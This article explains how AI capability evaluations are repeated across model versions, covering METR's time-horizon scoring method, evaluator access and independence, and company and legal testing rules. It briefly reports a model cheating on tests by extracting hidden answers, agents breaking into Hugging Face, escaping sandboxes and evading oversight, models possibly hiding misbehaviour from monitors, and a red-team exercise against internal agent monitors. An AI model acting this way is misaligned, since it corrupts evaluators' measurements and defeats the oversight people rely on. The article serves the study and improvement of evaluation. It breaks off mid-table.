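# Repeated capability evaluation of AI systems and the independence of evaluators

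## What repeated evaluation is and who does it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as whether it can break into a web server or work out a laboratory procedure. It does not cover what the system tends to do when nobody steers it, or how safely a company runs it. People commonly use "evaluation" for all three, as in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

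Repeated evaluation means measuring each version of an AI system as it comes out, often with a test that the testers have changed since the last round. Developers and outside testers have to repeat the tests because the systems keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies the model's release, is dated 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, followed sixty days later with new results.

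### The parts of a test

One such test is the capture-the-flag task, borrowed from computer security, in which the tester hides a short secret string, the flag, on a computer that the AI system has to get into. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses the format extensively, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The model receives an instruction and a command line. It writes commands one at a time, and the software around it runs each command and returns the output, until the model submits a string or runs out of time. If the string matches the flag, the task counts as solved.

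An evaluation's result depends on four things. The model version is one particular trained state of the model, whether or not the public can use it. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. The task suite is the set of tasks the model attempts; it includes several because solving one task is weak evidence of capability. The scoring rule defines what counts as success.

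Altering any of these can change the score. In 2024 the British and American government institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biological research questions. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model scored below human experts, but beat them in some instances when it had bioinformatics tools.

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is roughly the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, introduced the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained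 the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. All three figures came from the same data, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

Testers usually want to know the most a model can do, so they also try to get its best performance, which is called elicitation. UK AISI tries different prompts and settings, gives the model extra training on similar tasks, removes safeguards that make it refuse, and builds better harnesses. Even so, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. It also collects baselines, which are scores from human experts, novices or other models, because a percentage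 is hard to interpret without them.

### Why one test is not enough

An evaluation score applies only to the model version tested, and a newer model is not necessarily better at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier and very capable model, on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's system card. But in a simulated covert influence campaign, a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

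A released model's capabilities can also change after it is tested. UK AISI lists developments that can warrant another evaluation, such as the developer connecting the model to web search or increasing how much text it can take in, or outsiders publishing a new agent framework that lets it do more.

A repeat test can also check a forecast from the previous round. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. METR later measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found this in line with the existing trend. The forecast had held, though the true time horizon could have been anywhere between 75 and 350 minutes.

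Repeated evaluation is also the only way to measure a rate of progress. METR's best-known finding, drawn from a whole series of models, is that the length of task they could complete had doubled roughly every seven months, and more recently every three to four, as The Indian Express reported in 2026. Businesses and governments cite this rate far more often than any single result, so small inconsistencies between rounds of evaluation can do real damage.

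### The evaluation cycle

Each round of evaluation starts with choosing which version of the model to test. Developers save the model's state at intervals during training, and these saved versions are called checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time, with any risks that brings. Testing an early checkpoint allows an earlier warning, but that checkpoint may differ from the released product. In a survey of company practices, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had supplied both early and final versions of its o3 model.

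The evaluator then needs access to the model, and may get too little. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. When evaluators test a model through the developer's own servers, the developer could also record the test questions. If these later appear in training data, which is called contamination, the next model may reproduce memorized answers. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

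An evaluation can understate a model's ability if elicitation is weak, or overstate it if the harness is tuned on the same tasks used for scoring. UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe they are unobserved.

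Scoring is simple when there is a flag to match. A human expert or a second language model with a marking guide has to mark open-ended answers, and the second model sometimes marks them wrongly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, someone also had to decide how to treat successes achieved by forbidden means.

The evaluator then writes a report, which the developer often reads before the public does. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

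After that the evaluator may have to revise the test. A suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it no longer separates them. Long tasks delay saturation, but they cost more to write and to time with human workers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Harder tasks leave room for higher performance to register, but they make new scores no longer directly comparable with old ones. Evaluators try to fix this by linking, which means using models or tasks common to both editions to put the scores on one scale. The process repeats when the next version of the model arrives, and people judge that version against a record that includes any uncorrected error.

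Developers also run a shorter loop inside this one. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described it to NPR as testing, then fixes, then more testing, before a decision on release. Results from this shorter loop lead to changes in the model, while results from the longer loop lead to changes in the test. A programme that runs both at once has to work out how much of a new score comes from changes to the model and how much from changes to the test.

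### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. They have the most access to a model and know best how to get results from it, but they also have a product to sell. The Opus 5.5 system card, for example, covers chemical and biological risks, cyber skills, AI research and many other areas, and nearly all of its results come from Anthropic's own tests.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop. The term does not specify who pays for the evaluation or who approves the report. Some third parties are commercial contractors, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which evaluates models for Anthropic. Governments hire contractors too. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to work on its behalf. Under that arrangement, a developer could have a model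 tested and then decide whether to share the result with governments, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Developers could therefore withhold poor results, which could easily bias the public record towards favourable ones.

Specialist research groups, many of them non-profits, also evaluate models. METR focuses on whether models can carry out long tasks alone, especially in AI research. SecureBio covers biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Transluce, a non-profit, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These groups rely on varying mixtures of philanthropy,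 free computing and fees.

Government institutes can use classified knowledge in their evaluations, which matters for weapons and hacking. The two most active are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

Benchmark bodies, by contrast, maintain standard tests and publish scores for models from many developers side by side. Epoch AI combines results into a single Capabilities Index, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI and is unrelated to the similarly named organisation from which METR grew.

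### From ARC Evals to the pledges of 2026

That organisation was the Alignment Research Center. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded a project called ARC Evals within the centre. Early on, the project studied whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to copy itself. It became a separate non-profit named METR on 4 December 2023, according to METR's dated list of its work.

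OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's support for independent evaluation of early model checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. UK AISI started building its team that November. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint test, which compared a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous version and two OpenAI models. The new Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level.

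For a time, outside evaluation meant testing one model around its release. METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer shared its most capable internal model at the time, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models were released.

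The case grew stronger that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, an arrangement called embedded assessment. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with external auditors or evaluators. METR's team began at Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed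 the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

### Validity, comparability and credibility

More access and more evaluators improve some qualities of a result but not others. A result is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, comparable if one can fairly set it beside another result, and credible if people who were not involved in the evaluation have reason to believe it.

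Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. Its engineers write fifty new capture-the-flag tasks, read every transcript, and count a flag only if the model got it by breaking in. The company announces only that the model scored 40 out of 50. The figure is valid, but no other model has attempted those tasks, and the public has to take the company's word for the result.

Suppose instead that the engineers use fifty old tasks whose solutions both the new model and its predecessor saw in training. They run both models under identical conditions and announce scores of 40 for the new model and 30 for its predecessor. The scores are now comparable, but they largely measure memory, and the public still has to trust the company's report.

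Finally, a team with no ties to the company writes its own fifty tasks, gets the model for four days, and publishes every task, log and line of code. The model finds 12 flags. Anyone can confirm the count, so the result is credible. But the team's harness cut off long outputs, which made the model fail tasks it could have solved. The count therefore understates the model's ability, and it can't be compared with other models' results because nobody has run another model on this suite.

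Actual results have these properties to different degrees, and improving one can weaken another. Replacing leaked tasks improves validity but interrupts the series. Deep access to a company's systems lets an evaluator see better evidence, some of which it cannot publish. This happened in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and did, so readers know that they are taking much of the assessment on trust.

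## When a new model version is tested, and what sets the date

A sound test result is of little use if it arrives after the decision it should have informed. Four things can start a new round of testing: a planned release, a jump in a model's training compute or measured capability, a scheduled date, or an incident. Company policies and laws combine these triggers in different ways.

### The four triggers

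*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release. At that point the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards, and the version being tested is close to what the public will get. But the developer chooses the date, and testing stops just as outsiders begin to connect the model to new tools and find better ways of prompting it.

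Testing before release also depends on the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR tested these models on its own after release. For instance, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and METR published its report on 5 March.

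A trigger based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can prompt a test long before anyone plans to release the model. Developers know this figure as training proceeds, so they can pause training to test a large model. However, models also improve in ways that use little compute, such as extra training on narrow tasks or a better harness. A trigger based on measured capability would catch these gains, but the developer would have to test the model to find out whether a test was due.

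The developer must also decide how large a gain in capability calls for a new evaluation. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 is easier to decide, because comparing two models takes less judgement than comparing one with an abstract threshold.

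Testing at fixed intervals requires no such judgement. It can catch a series of small updates that add up to a large change, as well as improvements that users make to a model already on sale. METR's update for the fourth quarter of 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, follows this approach and covers public models in general instead of a single launch. Fixed intervals leave the time between test dates uncovered.

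Deadlines can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval between rounds of testing. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because it used the extra time to improve its elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Its review of the first year also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. The longer interval probably improved each round, but it also doubled the time a change could go unnoticed.

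An incident can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material forced them to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable. Such an investigation also starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, and it explains one event rather than measuring what the model can do in general.

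### What the rules require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, and every three months in any case. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the company would have warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. This is a serious problem for any testing schedule based on compute, because the gap between tests is safe only if developers can predict roughly how much capability the extra compute will bring.

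Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on regular reports instead. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and explicitly not with each new release. The report covers all of its public models and some internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

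Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also do so if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and in that case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The word "significantly" gives the company a lot of discretion. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it pointed out that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable for closely related models, but they work less well if the new model is better at one dangerous task without being better overall.

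The policy provides for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It requires an outside review of a Risk Report when two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose arrival coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Second, the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers comment on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic asks them to do so within 30 days. The policy does not require anyone outside the company to run a test.

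OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents for internal use if they substantially extend what the company's systems can do. Charnock and colleagues quote the framework's promise to work with third parties on testing "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's framework has a similar clause. A company can keep such a promise even if no outsider tests a given model.

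The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests along the way at trigger points that the developer defines in advance, for example by time or training compute. Appendix 3.5 obliges signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

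Future of Life Institute summarises two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. Both could apply quite often. Many releases are modest upgrades that a developer can compare with an earlier model, much as Anthropic did with Opus 5. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

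From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. The audit is "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a safety framework that describes how the developer uses third parties. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules, which need not involve measuring what its models can do. A developer that rarely invites outside testers could apparently pass if it had described its approach properly.

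None of these rules gives an outside evaluator the power to decide that a model needs testing now. The Frontier Model Forum says developers usually engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer normally judges when that is. The forum suggests that limited checks may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, but finding out how far away a model is requires a good measurement first.

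### Which version evaluators get

The choice of version depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For finding out what an ordinary user could do with a model, the right version to test is the public product, including its filters and tools. Anyone can test it without the developer's permission, but only after release. For finding out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, the product's filters don't matter, because the thief would not have to run them.

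For the second question, evaluators need a variant without safeguards. OpenAI uses additional training to make "helpful-only" models, which it defines as models that answer any request, even a harmful one. During the evaluation of GPT-5, it let cybersecurity and biology organisations test models both with and without safeguards. It also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

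Companies differ in how much access they give outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported having given outsiders a helpful-only model or a base model, neither of which has been trained to refuse requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave outsiders at most a preview version with the safety filters off. Switching off filters does not remove refusals the model learned in training, so evaluators with only this access may underestimate what it can do.

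A single report can include results from different versions of a model. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to test for covert influence. It tested how the model behaves as a coding agent without additional safeguards that the released product has. Both choices make sense, but they mean that some numbers in the system card don't describe the public product.

Testing an early checkpoint gives earlier warning, but developers keep training the model after the test. One remedy is to repeat the important tests on the final version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own investigations of both the snapshots and the final version. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round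 of safety evaluations.

If a new version is not retested, someone has to argue that its differences from the tested version do not matter. METR did this when it applied its conclusions about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging that the newer model had no changes critical to risk in its architecture, training incentives or affordances (what it is in a position to do). Outsiders can rarely check such things from a model's answers alone, so the argument is only as reliable as the information the developer provides.

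When the released version of a model differs from the tested one, Anthropic's policy requires a new analysis only if the released version is significantly more capable than the models the company has already analysed. Differences between versions also make testing errors hard to find later. To replicate a test, an evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to obtain. If a second evaluator gets a lower score, it may be impossible to tell whether the first one made a mistake or the model changed.

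### How long evaluators get

METR used its ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. Other METR staff were meanwhile spending months inside the company studying acceleration, according to a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

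The periods on record for earlier models are somewhat longer. Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before release:

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | more than two weeks, at most three |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | more than three weeks, at most five |
| xAI, Grok 4 | more than five weeks |

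The companies reported these figures themselves. Each figure is a maximum, so other evaluators of the same model may have had much less time. The xAI figure is also hard to interpret because the company did not name its evaluators.

Short access tends to make models look weaker than they are. Evaluators have to connect the model to their harness, find out why it fails on certain tasks, fix the failures their own setup caused, and run everything again. If they have two weeks and discover on the eighth day that the harness has been cutting off the model's output, they may not have time to repeat the long tasks. Anthropic found a three-month interval too tight for good elicitation even with full access to its own models, so outsiders with two weeks and less information are unlikely to do better.

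But Epoch AI found that a model holds the lead for a median of about seven weeks, so slow scrutiny risks describing a model that others have already overtaken. Ten business days fit well within that period, so METR's result on Opus 5.5 could come out while the model was still new. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This was an important criticism, but METR published it on 8 May, more than two months after the report.

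If the lead changed hands every seven weeks, it would do so three or four times within a six-month reporting interval and about seven times between annual audits in Illinois. The comparison is rough because the lead can pass between companies, so no single developer has to replace its best model that often. Still, only sixty days separated Opus 5 from Opus 5.5. To get more time without delaying releases, evaluators have to start while the model is still internal.

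### Models in internal use

Tests timed to a model's release do not cover the period when only the developer's own staff use it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testers completed their safety tests of GPT-5 only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. xAI and Z.ai reported that their external tests came before broad internal use.

The gap matters more now that developers use models as agents in their own research. An agent inside a company may have access to code, computing power and the systems that train later models. Charnock and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents evaded oversight, escaped from sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and reached outside systems before the models had received meaningful independent scrutiny. If a developer never releases a model, a test tied to release never happens.

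Anthropic's policy covers part of this gap. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Every internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one. The reports must also explain how the company decided to start using such models between reports. But the 30-day limit for a separate analysis starts when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, not when its staff begin to use it, so a slow determination delays the analysis without breaking the rule.

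Leaving out internal models also distorts the picture of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still claim that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate, but that the internal models METR was able to include make this claim untenable. Testing on a fixed schedule does not solve this problem if the evaluator has access only to public models, as in METR's quarterly update.

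METR has tried to combine scheduled assessments with internal access. Its list includes two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and another from August to October. It published only two reports on individual models in the first nine months of that year, compared with nine in all of 2025. This suggests that METR has been moving its effort away from individual launches, though two exercises are too few to establish a regular schedule.

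Even careful testing before release leaves some questions about a model unanswered. OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving during internal use, and METR warned that a future model with fewer recorded incidents might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

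An evaluator can examine those systems without waiting for a launch. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues, who recommend making such assessments continuous, report that this pilot found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

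## How test runs become a score for one model version

An evaluator has to turn hundreds or thousands of separate runs of a model version into one score. METR's time horizon is the best documented example, because METR has published its formulas, its code and an account of one of its mistakes. The figures below come mostly from version 1.1 of METR's task suite, introduced in January 2026, and from the smaller suite before it. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

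### Timing the tasks

Version 1.1 has about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 take a human only seconds, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, gives some examples. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a human three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs thirty times faster on graphics processors, takes eight hours.

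To get these times, METR hires professionals, whom it calls baseliners, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to work quickly. METR collected more than 800 attempts for the original suite of 170 tasks, totaling 2,529 hours.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make its task times about 25% longer.

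If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so the rest depended on such estimates.

### Running the model

METR describes the procedure on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix any failures that their setup causes. Then they run the model on the larger test set. The page gives six runs per task, while METR's March 2026 analysis gives eight as typical.

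The runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to start again when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. After the runs, they also check whether the model was allowed enough tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and whether it cheated.

METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, and METR sets a passing threshold for these. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target the baseliners were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of humans who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that achieves nothing. If a model passes six of its eight runs on a task, its success rate on that task is 0.75.

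### The formula

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and that it follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. For a task that takes a human time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

METR estimates two numbers for each model, h and β. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and with a smaller β the odds fall more slowly.

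A computer then looks for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It does this by maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where S is the model's observed success rate on the task and w is the task's weight. The weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size, because twenty variants of one problem are weaker evidence than twenty unrelated problems. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four tasks from families of one.

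Because the sum uses logarithms, a confident prediction that turns out wrong lowers it a lot. When a model fails a task, the sum falls by about 0.7 if the curve gave the model a 50% chance of success, and by about 6.9 if the curve gave it a 99.9% chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the shape of the whole curve.

With h and β in hand, METR can work out the horizon for any success rate p:

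p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. Suppose two invented models both have a 50% horizon of 720 minutes, or 12 hours. If the first has a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. If the second has a slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon is about 127 minutes. The second model can handle tasks almost twice as long at 80% reliability, even though both have the same headline figure. METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6 resemble the first model's, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

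The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and β, so it is not a separate measurement. As a result, METR points out, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement can make the fitted curve flatter.

At a 99% success rate, the formula gives the two invented models horizons of about 20 seconds and 2.3 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons. To do so, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

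A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

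### The confidence interval

METR uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how far off a horizon might be. A computer makes a new suite by drawing families at random from the old one, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

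The intervals are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Two tasks that take a human the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. If the suite contains many tasks that are easy for AI systems, every model's horizon goes up. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in the horizon of any one model. Comparisons between two models are also somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

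The bootstrap treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as correct, so errors in either do not widen the interval.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which it explained later that month in an analysis that also tested its other choices. Instead of maximising the sum above, the program had maximised ten times that sum, minus β², a penalty for steep slopes. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise. Here it made every curve slightly too flat.

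A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, and the suite has few long ones, so a curve that is too flat drops to 50% at a longer task length than it should. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the mistake tended to lower the 50% horizon, and it generally lowered 80% horizons for all models. All of these changes were small compared with the confidence intervals. But the mistake made progress look faster than it was, because it raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest.

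METR then tested reasonable choices that could have been different, including the shape of the curve. Even strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, but the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so the fitted curve flattens to allow for them. To show the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

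METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, another gave all models the same slope, and several drew the curve without assuming a particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and checking how well each method predicted the missing results. The version with a common slope did best, which METR took as a sign that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit. If so, a difference in slope like the one between the two invented models may often be noise.

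*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions another assumption, that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It instead estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

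The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks and refitted the curves, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were excluded. Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never completed.

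A drop like this could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that also involve making something run faster or score higher. METR thought it more likely that a handful of tasks had a large effect.

METR was least sure about errors in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded task times are probably too high, much as the top scorers in one exam tend to do a little worse in the next. This would inflate the horizons of models that can solve those tasks.

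METR could not remove the errors, so it added more at random, measured how much the time horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for leading models.

| How the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was calculated | Result |
|---|---|
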